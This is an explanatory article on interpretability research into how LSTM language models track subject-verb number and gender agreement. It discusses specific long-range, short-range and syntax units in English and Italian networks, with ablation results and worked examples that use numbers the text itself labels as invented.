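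To test whether the network relies on the information the classifiers detect, the team paused it right after the subject and slightly changed its outputs and cell states to bring the classifiers' predictions closer to the correct number. They then ran the network on the rest of the sentence. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unmodified network slightly favoured "suggest", while the modified one clearly favoured "suggests". The table gives the results on the English sentences of Gulordava and colleagues.

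| Sentences | Number of sentences | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Additional correct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | 78.1% | 85.4% | 3 |
| Nonsense | 369 | 70.7% | 75.6% | 18 |

The improvement on the original sentences is small, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the percentages. The method also needs the correct answer to determine the direction of the push, so it could not improve a language model in ordinary use. It does show that the network uses at least some of the information that the classifiers detect.

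### Decoding number without the two long-range units

Lakretz and colleagues used a similar method in 2019 to look for number information outside units 776 and 988. They trained a linear classifier on the cell states of all the other units at the subject, then tested it at every word of the sentence. They did this only for the incongruent NounPP conditions, SP and PS.

They measured performance by AUC, the "area under the curve". Suppose the classifier gives each sentence a score that is higher the more its activity looks plural. The AUC is then the probability that a randomly chosen sentence with a plural subject scores higher than a randomly chosen one with a singular subject:

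$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{score}_{\text{plural subject}} > \text{score}_{\text{singular subject}})$$

An AUC of 1 means that the classifier ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is chance. At the second noun, there are three simple possibilities:

| What the other units encode | Score after "the boys near the car" | Score after "the boy near the cars" | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject's number | high | low | 1 |
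| No number | unrelated to number | unrelated to number | 0.5 |
| The last noun's number | low | high | 0 |

The AUC stayed fairly high through "near the" and then fell to zero around the second noun. An AUC of zero means that the classifier ranks every pair backwards, which it could not do without reliable information about number. The other units had therefore switched to encoding the attractor's number. When Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier on unit 776 or unit 988 alone, its AUC remained high throughout.

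The team used only incongruent sentences. If they had included all four conditions, the last noun would have matched the subject in number in half of the sentences and differed in the other half. Even a perfect code for the last noun's number would then have given an AUC of 0.5, and the information would have seemed to disappear.

However, a classifier trained at the subject can detect number only in the form it has there. Giulianelli and colleagues found that this form changes soon afterwards, so the other units could in principle also encode the subject's number in a form that the classifier misses. If they do, the ablations show that this encoding is not strong enough to replace a long-range unit.

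### Ten units that follow the last noun

Lakretz and colleagues identified ten units in the second layer that behave this way and called them short-range number units. Like the long-range units, each has separate groups of output weights for singular and plural verb forms. At the subject, the cell state of a single short-range unit is enough to decode the subject's number with an AUC above 0.9. When a noun of the other number appears, the AUC falls to zero. Lakretz and colleagues later found ten such units in a search of the Italian network as well.

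They describe this part of the mechanism as "distributed", but its ten units are only 1.5% of the layer. It is distributed only compared with the long-range mechanism, which has one unit for singular and one for plural.

A unit that encodes the number of the last noun usually predicts the verb's number correctly, because so few Wikipedia sentences have an attractor. Training on next-word prediction therefore rewards this encoding in the great majority of sentences, even though it ignores sentence structure.

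To check whether the network needs these units, the team ablated all ten together, and then all twelve number units. Removing any ten units could do some damage, so they compared the results with 1,000 ablations of random sets of the same size. In the easy templates (Simple, Adv and 2Adv), both ablations lowered accuracy significantly more than the random ones (p < 0.01).

Lakretz and colleagues do not report how far accuracy fell, so this result is hard to weigh. The intact network makes almost no errors on these templates, and if random ablations hardly change that, a drop of a few points would be statistically significant. The result does show that the long-range units cannot fully make up for the loss of the short-range ones, even in easy sentences.

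### How the two kinds of unit add up

The output layer adds up the contributions of both kinds of unit. Write $L$ for the combined contribution of the long-range units and $S$ for that of the ten short-range units. Leaving out everything else,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{greet})}{P(\text{greets})} = L + S$$

A positive total favours "greet" and a negative one favours "greets". The values in the following table are again invented. The long-range units contribute 1.7 in the direction of the subject's grammatical number, and the short-range units contribute 1.5 in the direction of the last noun's.

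| Words read | $L$ | $S$ | Total | Without long-range units | Without short-range units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boys | +1.7 | +1.5 | +3.2 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| the boy probably | −1.7 | −1.5 | −3.2 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| the boys near the car | +1.7 | −1.5 | +0.2 | −1.5 | +1.7 |
| the boy near the cars | −1.7 | +1.5 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.7 |

After "the boy probably", both contributions are negative. Removing the long-range units changes the total from −3.2 to −1.5, so "greets" is still more probable, though by a smaller margin, and ablating unit 988 therefore causes no errors in this sentence. Ablating unit 776 has even less effect because it mainly signals plural subjects.

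After "the boys near the car", the two contributions have opposite signs and nearly cancel. The network still gives "greet" the higher probability, but the odds are only $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.2 to 1, compared with about 25 to 1 after "the boys".

In the real network, contributions vary with the noun and the verb. If the short-range units have larger weights to another verb and contribute 2.0 instead of 1.5, the total after "the boy near the cars" is −1.7 + 2.0 = +0.3. The network then predicts the plural form even though its long-range units correctly signal a singular subject. The same variation could explain why removing the short-range units does some harm in easy sentences, where the table implies none.

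Two earlier results make sense if the short-range signal also fades from word to word. Ablating one long-range unit lowers accuracy in CoAdv sentences ("the boy openly and deliberately greets"), perhaps because three words are enough to weaken the short-range signal. Adding an adverb after the attractor improves accuracy, as expected if the attractor's signal fades further over the extra word. *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement* (2023) reports a comparable effect in people, who made fewer errors in at least some sentences when the attractor was further from the verb, but behavioural evidence cannot show whether anything like a short-range unit is responsible.

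### Whether short-range units cause the errors

Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units almost always signal the right number, even when the network as a whole predicts the wrong verb form. They suggest that interference from the short-range units may cause these errors. They call the observation qualitative, give no figures for it, and leave the interaction between the two kinds of unit to future work.

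Two later studies of the same network tested parts of this explanation. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) divided every unit's activity into a part that comes from the subject and a part that comes from everything else. They carried both parts forward word by word to the output layer, then kept only the subject's part and checked which verb form scored higher. If other words cause the errors, removing their part should raise accuracy.

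In Lu and colleagues' averaging experiments, overall accuracy rose when they held constant what the network writes at the second noun. They also give results for each condition. Their scores for the full network are lower than those from 2019, so each study needs its own baseline. The table shows accuracy in percent on NounPP sentences.

| Condition | Jumelet and colleagues: full network | Subject's part only | Lu and colleagues: full network | Second noun's values fixed |
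|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 99.2 | 93.0 | 95 | 95 |
| SP | 87.2 | 90.3 | 74 | 94 |
| PS | 92.0 | 100 | 80 | 92 |
| PP | 99.0 | 100 | 97 | 91 |

Both interventions help in the two incongruent conditions. In Lu's experiment, the error rate falls from 26% to 6% for SP and from 20% to 8% for PS, so the second noun accounts for most of the errors. Lu and colleagues also found that an attractor leaves the subject's influence along its main route through the network intact and adds an opposing influence of its own, much as in the invented sums above.

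The attractor's influence runs through the long-range units as well as the short-range ones. In SP sentences, the second noun's contribution through unit 776 was lower than those through about 94% of the other second-layer units, and its contribution through unit 988 was lower than about 85%. Since the attractor mostly favours the wrong verb form in these sentences, the low ranks mean that both units pass on part of its effect. The gates of the long-range units apparently let in some of the attractor's number. This is compatible with the observation from 2019, since a unit can still signal the right number after the attractor has weakened its value.

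Jumelet and colleagues found that the constants in the formulas for the gates and candidate values, which are the same for every sentence, also favor singular verbs. When they kept only the contribution of these constants, the network chose the correct verb in at least 98.8% of NounPP sentences with a singular subject, but in at most 7% of those with a plural subject. Singular is therefore the network's default number, even though the plural forms of the test verbs are more than five times as common in its training text. This contradicts Lakretz and colleagues' suggestion that the network defaults to the more frequent plural form.

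A singular default could also explain why ablating unit 776 causes errors even in "the boys near the cars". Without this plural unit, the default may sometimes outweigh the short-range units. In the matching singular sentences, the default supports the right answer, so the network doesn't need unit 988.

Giulianelli and colleagues' findings suggest a third source of errors, a weak or faulty record of the number at the subject. Their correction at the subject reduced errors from nine to six on original sentences and from 108 to 90 on nonsense sentences, including any new errors it caused. Most errors remained, although a stronger correction might have removed more.

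The most direct test would be to ablate the ten short-range units and measure accuracy on SP and PS sentences. If those units cause the errors, accuracy should rise, as in the last column of the table of invented sums. Lakretz and colleagues ran this ablation but report results only for the easy templates, and neither Jumelet's team nor Lu's switched off the short-range units separately.

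## The syntax unit that controls the number units' gates

In "the boys near the cars", unit 776 has to open its input gate at "boys" and keep it shut at "cars". Both words are plural nouns, so the gate has to depend on something besides the word itself. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that other units track the sentence's structure and control the number units' gates. They called these other units syntax units and searched for them with a test that does not involve number.

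### Finding units that follow sentence structure

For the search, the team described the structure at each word by the number of open syntactic nodes, a measure Nelson and colleagues had used in 2017 to study brain activity during sentence processing. An open node is a piece of the sentence that has not yet become part of a finished phrase. The table shows this count for a familiar sentence.

| Word read | Separate pieces so far | Open nodes |
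|---|---|---|
| the | the | 1 |
| boys | the + boys | 2 |
| near | the + boys + near | 3 |
| the | the + boys + near + the | 4 |
| car | the + boys + near + the + car | 5 |
| greet | [the boys near the car] + greet | 2 |

The count drops at "greet" because the five words of the subject now form one finished phrase. The paper's own example is "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", whose words have counts of 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3 and 4. The count stays at 3 from "ecstatic" to "cousins" because "really ecstatic" becomes one finished phrase just as "cousins" adds a new piece.

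Later words tend to have more open nodes, so a unit that only counted words would seem to follow structure. To rule this out, the team generated 300 sentences of each length from 2 to 25 words. They then sampled words in positions 7 to 12 with 3 to 8 open nodes, evenly across all possible combinations of the two. The final set has 4,033 word positions from 1,303 sentences.

They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the count from the outputs of all 1,300 units:

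$$\text{open nodes} \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{1300} w_j h_j$$

The regression accounted for 85% of the variance in the count on held-out data ($R^2 = 0.85$). With counts spread evenly from 3 to 8, that corresponds to a typical error of about two thirds of a node. Adding word frequency to the regression made almost no difference.

The network's activity therefore contains a good deal of information about structure, but the network may not use it. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020), a review of the field, gives an example from networks that turn statements into questions. A classifier could use these networks' activity to identify both the auxiliary verb they had to move and an irrelevant one earlier in the sentence, regardless of which one a network's behaviour depended on.

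Lakretz and colleagues kept the units whose regression weights were more than three standard deviations from the average, or about 0.24 in either direction. Passing this cut-off is weak evidence on its own. If the weights followed a bell curve, three or four out of 1,300 would be that extreme by chance, and a unit's weight also depends on which other units carry the same information. So the team ablated all the selected units together and, as with the short-range units, compared the damage with that from ablating 1,000 random sets.

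| Test | Condition | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| NounPP | SP | < 0.001 |
| NounPP | PS | 0.052 |
| NounPPAdv | SP | 0.011 |
| NounPPAdv | PS | 0.034 |
| Linzen's corpus sentences | mixed | 0.024 |

A p-value of 0.024 means that about 24 of the 1,000 random sets did at least as much damage. Four of the five results are below the usual threshold of 0.05. A strict correction for running five tests would lower the threshold to 0.01, and only the SP result for NounPP would pass. But all five results are in the same direction, so chance is not very likely to explain the whole pattern.

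The paper does not report how far accuracy fell, but the strongest result (p < 0.001) suggests a large effect. If the group had ten units, around eight of the random sets would have included unit 988, whose removal alone brings accuracy on these sentences close to chance. To reach that p-value, removing the syntax units would have had to lower accuracy more than removing any of those sets.

### Unit 1150

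Unit 1150, in the second layer, had one of the highest weights in the regression and by far the clearest pattern of activity. Its cell state rises from the subject to the verb and drops sharply afterwards. Lakretz and colleagues plotted it for four kinds of sentence:

- sentences with two adverbs before the verb ("the boy most probably greets");
- NounPP sentences ("the boy near the car greets");
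- sentences with a relative clause that has a verb of its own, such as "the boy that likes the dogs greets";
- very long sentences with two nouns and two verbs between the subject and its verb.

The last two are the most informative, because the unit's activity does not collapse at the first verb. Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020), in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, add that the activity stays positive until the main verb, where it changes sign.

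Unit 1150's activity differs from the count of open nodes, even though that count led to the unit's discovery. In "the boy most probably greets", the count stays at 3 from "probably" to "greets", but the unit's activity drops at the verb. The unit therefore seems to mark that the main subject still lacks its verb, which often coincides with a high number of open nodes. The team found no easily interpretable pattern in the other syntax units, which may follow other aspects of structure or do something else.

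Unit 1150's output weights to singular and plural verb forms do not fall into separate groups, so it cannot directly favour "greet" over "greets" and can affect agreement only through other units. Lakretz, Dehaene and King compare it with the HOLD register in augmented transition networks, a classic design for programs that parse sentences. Such a program puts an item in HOLD if it belongs with a later word, and retrieves it when the verb arrives. Unit 1150 has similar timing, but it does not store the subject's number, which is held in units 776 and 988.

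Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, studied the same network with a method that needs no grammatical analysis. They took 77 long sentences from an English translation of *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by ", and". They replaced the first part with text from elsewhere in the novel and measured how many words of the unchanged second part it took for the effect on each unit to fall by half. The effect halved in fewer than three words for about 70% of the 635 second-layer units they could measure. For unit 1150 it took about seven words, the 64th longest time among those units.

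Units 776 and 988 had timescales of only about three words after ", and", even though they carry number over long distances. Their proposed function predicts a short timescale here, because ", and" often introduces a new clause with a new subject, whose number should replace the old one in these units.

### How one signal sets both gates

Lakretz and colleagues next examined the connections from every unit in the second layer to the gates of units 776 and 988. They multiplied each weight by the sending unit's highest output during NounPP sentences. The table gives the strength of unit 1150's connections as z-scores, the number of standard deviations each is from the average.

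| Receiving unit | Forget gate | Input gate |
|---|---|---|
| 776 (plural) | +8.1 | −16.2 |
| 988 (singular) | +11.2 | −7.2 |

Each of the four gates gets its strongest incoming connection from unit 1150. Each gate has 650 such connections, and if they followed a bell curve, even the most extreme would usually be within four standard deviations of the mean. The connection at −16.2 standard deviations accounts for about 40% of the variance among all 650 (16.2² divided by 650).

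Chien and colleagues found the same unit by comparing each unit's outgoing weights with one another, without multiplying them by activity. Among roughly 845,000 connections from second-layer units to the layer's input and forget gates, 258 were more than five standard deviations from the average. Unit 1150 had more of these than any other unit, and they led mainly to units with medium or long timescales. Its strong connections therefore extend well beyond the two number units, so agreement may be only one of its uses. Both teams analyzed the same trained weights, so we cannot tell from their results whether other networks develop such a unit.

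The signs of the weights matter as much as their size. An LSTM computes a gate by adding up its weighted inputs and passing the total through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Write $h$ for the output of unit 1150 and suppose, with invented weights, that it feeds a number unit's forget gate with a weight of +5 and its input gate with a weight of −5. Leaving out all other inputs,

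$$f = \sigma(5h), \qquad i = \sigma(-5h)$$

Now let the number unit have a stored value of −0.9 and a new candidate value of +0.9.

| Output of unit 1150 | Forget gate $f$ | Input gate $i$ | New cell state |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | σ(4) = 0.98 | σ(−4) = 0.02 | −0.87 |
| −0.8 | σ(−4) = 0.02 | σ(4) = 0.98 | +0.87 |

When the syntax unit's signal is positive, a number unit keeps almost all of its old value and takes in almost nothing new. When the signal turns negative, both gates reverse and the new value replaces the old one. Lakretz and colleagues call the positive signal a "remember flag" and the negative one an "update flag".

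Both number units receive the same flag, so the flag alone cannot explain why only unit 776 opens its input gate for a plural subject. The noun must also contribute. In the next example, which again uses invented values, a plural noun adds 1 to the total at unit 776's input gate, and a singular noun subtracts 6.

| Noun read | From the noun | From unit 1150 | Total | Input gate of unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
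| boys (subject) | +1 | +4 | 5 | 0.99 |
| boy (subject) | −6 | +4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| cars (attractor) | +1 | −4 | −3 | 0.05 |
| car (attractor) | −6 | −4 | −10 | 0.00 |

The gate opens wide only if the noun is plural and unit 1150 signals an update. "Boys" and "cars" make the same contribution, but the gate is at 0.99 for "boys" and 0.05 for "cars".

This control lags by one word, because a gate receives the other units' outputs from the previous word. Unit 1150 therefore has to be negative after "the" for the gate to open at "boys". When the unit's activity changes sign at the verb, the number units' gates respond only at the next word. The delay does no harm, since the network has already predicted the verb by then.

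The gradual rise in unit 1150's activity may also explain why the number units' input gates are still partly open at the word after the subject. At that word, the activity has only just begun to build up and may be too weak to close the gates completely. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the delay helps with compound nouns. This could still be true, but the gates would behave this way even if the delay had no use.

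### How the number units inhibit each other

The two number units are also connected to each other, with positive weights in both directions to the input and forget gates. The weights from 776 to 988 are more than three standard deviations from the average. Both units use negative values for the number they store, so an active unit's output, multiplied by these positive weights, pushes both gates of the other unit towards zero. Lakretz and colleagues call this mutual inhibition.

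In "the boys near the car", for instance, unit 776 might have an output of −0.85 and a weight of +3 to the gates of unit 988, so it adds −2.55 to the total at each gate. Suppose the input gate's total would otherwise be −3 when the network reads "car", which would leave the gate 5% open. Unit 776 lowers the total to −5.55 and the gate to about 0.4%, which lets in much less of the attractor's number. At the forget gate, it lowers the total from +4 to +1.45 and the gate from 98% to 81% open. Whatever gets into unit 988 then fades by about a fifth with each word.

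Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the inhibition helps the output layer receive one clear signal instead of two conflicting ones. The inhibition also complicates their ablation of unit 776, which both removes the plural signal and lets unit 988 take in more of a singular attractor. This may be one reason ablating 776 does more damage on NounPP sentences than ablating 988.

### Whether the circuit is syntactic

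In answer to the dispute of 2018, the researchers conclude that surface shortcuts cannot fully explain the network's agreement, and that it has to some extent learned to build and use representations of structure. Linzen and Baroni go further, writing that the network's units "implement a genuine syntax-based rule", though Baroni was also an author of the 2019 study. They describe a circuit of several units as controlling the number units, but the connection analysis supports only one controlling unit, because the other syntax units had no clear interaction with units 776 and 988.

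There is good evidence that unit 1150 controls the number units' gates. The team found the unit by predicting sentence structure, without using any information about agreement, yet it has the strongest connections to the gates that need a structural signal. All four connections have the right sign. A timer that ran for a fixed number of words could not produce the unit's activity, because the distance to the verb varies widely across the four constructions. A rule that resets at the next verb could not produce it either, because the activity continues past the verb inside a relative clause.

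It is less certain that the number units depend on unit 1150. The 2019 study inferred this from the weights and the timing of the unit's activity, and its reported ablation of syntax units removed the whole group. Lakretz, Dehaene and King nevertheless write that the unit's connections were shown to be crucial for writing and erasing number.

In the original search for number units, ablating unit 1150 alone had no effect comparable to that of ablating 776 or 988. This result is hard to reconcile with a crucial role for unit 1150. In the simplified example, setting its output to zero would leave both gates at 0.5. The stored number would then shrink to an eighth of its value over "near the car", while the attractor's number would enter through the half-open input gate.

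Something else must therefore help hold the gates in place. If other inputs added 3 to the total at the forget gate, the gate would be at 0.95 without unit 1150, and 86% of the stored value would remain after the three words. Ablating unit 1150 might then do little harm in short sentences, even if the intact network relies on it in longer ones. Alternatively, other units may take over when unit 1150 is missing, which would fit the stronger effect of removing the whole group.

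No published experiment on this network settles this question. De Cao and colleagues searched for units that reverse the verb's number and never selected unit 1150, but their search was not suited to finding it. Forcing the update flag at every word of "the boys near the car" might make the network agree with "car", but in "the boys near the cars" it would only replace one plural with another. The search also penalized changes to other predictions, which counts against unit 1150 because it has strong connections to many units. Chien and colleagues ablated nine highly interconnected units, which they call controllers, and this made the network worse at predicting words in general. They ablated these units only as a group and did not test agreement.

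A more informative intervention would reverse the sign of unit 1150's output just before "car" and change nothing else. If the unit controls the gates, the number units should then discard "plural" and store "singular", and the network should assign "greets" a higher probability than "greet".

Even if unit 1150 does control the gates, its signal may follow something simpler than the structure of the sentence. In all the sentences used for the plots, the first noun is the main subject, so a unit that became active at the first noun and stayed active until that noun's verb would look the same. Such a unit would still have to skip the verb in a relative clause, but a crude rule might be enough, such as skipping one verb for every "that". Sampling words from different positions does not remove this problem, because it only makes the count of open nodes independent of a word's position in the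 sentence.

Sentences in which another noun comes before the subject, such as "after the party the boys greet the guy", would show whether unit 1150 follows the subject or just the first noun. It should become active at "party" if it follows the first noun, but only at "boys" if it follows the subject. Linzen and Baroni list undue attention to the first noun, even when it is not the subject, among the simple heuristics that LSTM language models use. Unit 1150 could partly explain this heuristic, but nobody has published its activity in such sentences.

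Unit 1150 tracks an unfinished link between a subject and its verb, including across some embedded clauses, and it has the right connections to regulate the storage of number. A rule based on distance or on the nearest noun could not do this. But the evidence does not show that the network can identify the subject wherever it appears, so it supports a more limited claim than a "genuine syntax-based rule".

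It is also unclear how common such a unit is. Lakretz and colleagues say they replicated their key findings in networks with other starting weights and settings, but not whether these networks included a counterpart of unit 1150. In preliminary tests on a smaller LSTM and on a gated recurrent unit network, a related design, Chien and colleagues again found only a few units with long timescales, but these units did not tend to have more strong connections to gates in either network.

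Lakretz and colleagues lacked the resources to search for syntax units in their later study of the Italian network. They assume that similar units exist, since the network handles long-distance agreement correctly and something has to control the gates of its number units. This is plausible, but it infers a mechanism from correct behaviour, and in the 2019 study they had set out to replace such inferences with direct evidence.

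## Repeating the finding in Italian, for gender and across twenty networks

Units 776, 988 and 1150 all belong to one English network, so they could be an accident of one training run or a peculiarity of English. Lakretz and colleagues examined both possibilities in their Italian study (preprint 2020, published in *Cognition* in 2021). They looked for number units in an Italian network, extended the search to grammatical gender, and trained 19 more Italian networks to see whether the same mechanism would develop each time.

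### Why Italian

The Italian network comes from the same team as the English one and has the same design. It was trained on about 80 million words from the Italian Wikipedia.

One reason for choosing Italian is that the English plural verb form is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you", so a network may favor it for reasons unrelated to plural subjects. In Italian, "conoscono" ("they know") differs from the infinitive "conoscere" and from the forms used with "I" and "you".

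The Italian network is also more accurate than the English one when a clause separates the subject from its verb. On such sentences, Gulordava and colleagues measured 93.3% accuracy in Italian and 89.6% in English. On nonsense versions of the sentences, accuracy was 92.5% in Italian and 68.7% in English. They suspect that richer word endings lead a network to keep track of grammar. Lakretz and colleagues needed a network that could handle embedded clauses because they planned to test it on nested dependencies.

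Italian adjectives also agree with the subject in gender. In "il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("the boy next to the woman is short"), "basso" is masculine because "ragazzo" is. The feminine "bassa" would match the attractor, "donna". The Italian experiments could therefore test whether the network processes gender in the same way as number.

Italian also differs from English in marking number on the article as well as the noun, as in "il ragazzo" and "i ragazzi". The network can therefore detect the subject's number one word earlier than in English, but an attractor's article can also interfere one word earlier.

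### Unit 815

Lakretz and colleagues ablated each of the 1,300 units in turn and tested the network on the Italian version of NounPP ("il ragazzo accanto alla donna conosce"). The most important unit was number 815, in the second layer. The table compares the effect of removing it with the English ablations.

| Network | SP | PS |
|---|---|---|
| English, intact | 87.2% | 92.0% |
| English, without the unit for the subject's number | 54.2% | 48.0% |
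| Italian, intact | 98% | 94% |
| Italian, without unit 815 | 95% | 75% |

No single ablation brings the Italian network to chance. Removing unit 815 lowers accuracy by 19 points with plural subjects and only 3 with singular ones. The 3-point loss is still about 30 standard deviations from the average ablation effect, because removing almost any other unit has almost no effect on SP sentences. A unit can therefore have a huge z-score even if the network can do without it.

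Unit 815 also encodes number differently from the English units. Its cell state is positive after a plural subject and negative after a singular one, and it keeps that value past the attractor. Lakretz and colleagues call this "bi-polar" coding. The English units are "uni-polar", meaning each departs clearly from its resting value for only one of the two numbers.

Zeroing a uni-polar plural unit amounts to a false "singular", but for a bi-polar unit, zero lies between the two values and favors neither. This may partly explain why the Italian ablation does less harm. It also does less harm because other units help. Three more units (782, 860 and 1119) had clear effects on PS sentences when removed alone, and 1119 also had a clear effect on SP sentences.

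### Removing several units together

To find out how many units share this function, Lakretz and colleagues used the ranking from the single ablations to remove the top unit, then the top two, and so on up to the top ten, measuring accuracy each time. They call this top-k ablation, where *k* is the number of units removed.

They ran it on Gulordava's Italian network and on the 19 new ones. All 20 had the same design, training text and training settings, and differed only in their random initial weights.

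In every network, at least one single ablation stood out by more than 17 standard deviations, but none reached chance. With more units removed, the results for PS sentences were as follows:

- Average accuracy reached chance at *k* = 2.
- Every network had reached chance by the time it had lost three units.
- Average accuracy then continued to fall, to around 0.1.

An accuracy of 0.1 means the damaged networks chose the singular verb for about nine in ten plural subjects. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that all 20 networks default to the singular.

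The PS result alone does not establish this, because the attractor is singular and short-range number units, which follow the last noun, also favor a singular verb once the long-range units are gone. SP sentences separate the two explanations, since their short-range units favor the plural while a singular default would favor the correct verb. Accuracy was higher for SP than for PS in all 20 networks, and the average difference was significant at every *k*, including zero. If the short-range units alone explained the errors, accuracy should have fallen about equally in both conditions, unless singular nouns affect those units more strongly than plural nouns do. PP sentences would be a cleaner test, since nothing in "the boys near the cars" suggests a singular verb, but the published top-k results cover only SP and PS.

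### The same mechanism, in two versions

Ablation shows that a few units matter but not whether they work like units 776 and 988, so Lakretz and colleagues plotted the gates and cell state of the top-ranked unit in each network. In 19 of the 20, the input gate opens at the subject and then closes until the verb, the forget gate stays high, and the cell state carries the subject's number past the attractor.

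Seven of these 19 networks have a bi-polar top unit, like unit 815, whose input gate opens for both singular and plural subjects. In the other 12, the top unit is uni-polar, and in the examples that Lakretz and colleagues show, its gate opens only for plural subjects. So the English arrangement, with a separate unit for each number, isn't the only solution and may not be the usual one.

The mechanism weakens quickly down the ranking. In Gulordava's Italian network, the second-ranked unit also stores the plural over a distance, but less reliably, and an attractor's article disturbs its output. The third shows no clear long-range pattern. Multiplying each unit's output weights by its average activity just before the verb also shows this decline, with only the top four units clearly separating singular from plural verbs. Averaged over all 20 networks, this effect on the verb shrinks steadily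 with rank.

This is good evidence that the mechanism does not depend on lucky starting weights. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism would appear in networks of other sizes or ones trained on other kinds of text, because the 20 networks were identical in those respects.

Lakretz and colleagues guess that so few units store long-range number because an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately. To protect a number stored in one unit, the network has to control one forget gate and one input gate. If the number were spread over 200 units, the network would have to open and close 200 pairs of gates at the right words. Gating would therefore push simple features such as number into few units, while word meanings could remain spread over many. The researchers did not test this idea, which would require comparing networks with and without gates.

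### Gender units

For gender, Lakretz and colleagues repeated both kinds of ablation and compared the probabilities of the masculine and feminine adjectives. Removing one unit sharply reduced average accuracy. With three units removed, it was 0.56 for a masculine subject with a feminine attractor and 0.52 for the reverse.

The top gender unit in Gulordava's Italian network is unit 1100. Its cell state is positive after feminine subjects and negative after masculine ones, and its output weights form separate groups for masculine and feminine adjectives. It has to hold its value one word longer than a number unit does, because the network predicts the adjective only after processing "è".

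Holding gender for that extra word might be easier than it seems. If a counterpart of the English unit 1150 controls these gates and changes sign at the verb, its signal reaches them one word later, just after the network has predicted "basso". With an adverb in between, as in "è molto basso" ("is very short"), the signal would arrive before that prediction. The test sentences always put the adjective right after "è", so they cannot show whether gender units follow the same signal as number units or a separate one.

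Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the networks handle number and gender independently. The top units for the two features are different (815 and 1100), which supports this, but the researchers do not report the direct test of removing the number units and measuring gender agreement. The two features seem to be separate at the output. A principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of vectors varies, separated singular from plural adjectives along the first direction and masculine from feminine along the second.

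They found no default gender comparable to the default number. Gender therefore shows the sparse code more clearly, because the network has no default to fall back on and losing a few units hurts its performance on masculine and feminine subjects to a similar degree.

### Measuring the default with contextual decomposition

The Italian result is relevant to the disagreement about the English network's default number. Lakretz and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the default was plural, and Jumelet and colleagues then found that it was singular. How far these two claims can be reconciled depends on what Jumelet's method measures.

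The method, contextual decomposition, can separate the contribution of any chosen source, not just the subject. Write $\beta$ for the source's part of a value and $\gamma$ for the rest. The output layer only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, so a word's score splits cleanly:

$$z = D\beta + D\gamma + b$$

Here $D$ stands for the output weights and $b$ for the output layer's constant for each word. Two complications arise inside the LSTM.

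Applying tanh or $\sigma$ to a sum does not give the sum of the separate results. Suppose the subject adds 1 to the total inside a tanh and the other words add 0.5, giving tanh(1.5) = 0.91. If the subject comes first, its share is tanh(1) = 0.76. If it comes second, its share is the increase from tanh(0.5) to tanh(1.5), or 0.44. Jumelet and colleagues average over all possible orders, which gives the subject 0.60 and the other words 0.30. This average is called a Shapley value, after a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff.

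The other complication is that gates multiply stored values. Each gate and the candidate value have a part from $\beta$, a part from $\gamma$ and a part from the constants, while the old cell state has parts only from $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The update equation therefore expands into 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 15 products, and the researcher has to decide which to attribute to the chosen source. When Jumelet and colleagues trace the subject, they include products in which other words set the gate but the stored value comes from the subject. They reason that the subject determines the verb's form, while the words in between determine when the network has to use it.

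To measure the default, they chose the constants and the network's state before the sentence begins as the source. Words could then contribute only by opening and closing gates. In another version, they kept the subject's contribution but dropped every product involving an LSTM constant. The table gives percent accuracy with and without the output layer's constants.

| Sentences | Full network | LSTM constants only | Same, plus output constants | Subject without LSTM constants | Same, plus output constants |
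|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, S | 100 | 100 | 97.3 | 86.3 | 69.7 |
| Simple, P | 100 | 7.7 | 32.7 | 100 | 100 |
| NounPP, SS | 99.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 88.7 | 72.7 |
| NounPP, SP | 87.2 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 83.5 | 60.5 |
| NounPP, PS | 92.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| NounPP, PP | 99.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 100 | 99.8 |

The LSTM constants alone produce the singular default. Without them, accuracy is close to perfect for plural subjects and lower for singular ones. Jumelet and colleagues describe this as a strong preference for the plural, which seems overstated, because a network with such a preference would get most singular subjects wrong, and this one gets at least 60.5% right. Much of the shortfall also comes from the output constants, without which the SP score is 83.5%.

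The size of these effects also depends on the method. In an earlier version of the analysis, the constants always came first in the averaging, which gave them a larger share. The last column for SP was then 14.3% instead of 60.5%. The constants' preference for the singular was equally clear in both versions, so it is the safer finding. Jumelet and colleagues report similar results for a much larger language model from Google.

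They found a default for English pronouns too. After openings like "The monk liked the nun, because", the constants alone always ranked "he" above "she". The full network did so in only 1.2% of sentences when both people were unambiguously female, but in 84.6% when both had stereotypically female jobs, such as nurse or housekeeper. This need not conflict with the missing gender default in Italian, because an Italian adjective has to match a noun whose gender is fixed, while a pronoun refers to a person whose sex the text may leave open.

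### Can the findings be reconciled?

Most subjects in Linzen's Wikipedia sentences are singular, so singular is probably the more frequent number in the situations where the network needs a default. The singular default surprised Jumelet and colleagues because plural verb forms are much more common in the training text, but a count of those forms includes uses such as "to greet" and "you greet", which Linzen's sentences exclude.

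This suggests that the network learned two opposing preferences. The output constants reflect how often a word occurs overall, so they favor "greet", and adding them moves nearly every score in the table towards the plural. The LSTM constants may reflect what usually follows a noun, so they favor "greets". On this reading, the 2019 suggestion is correct for the output layer but not for the network as a whole.

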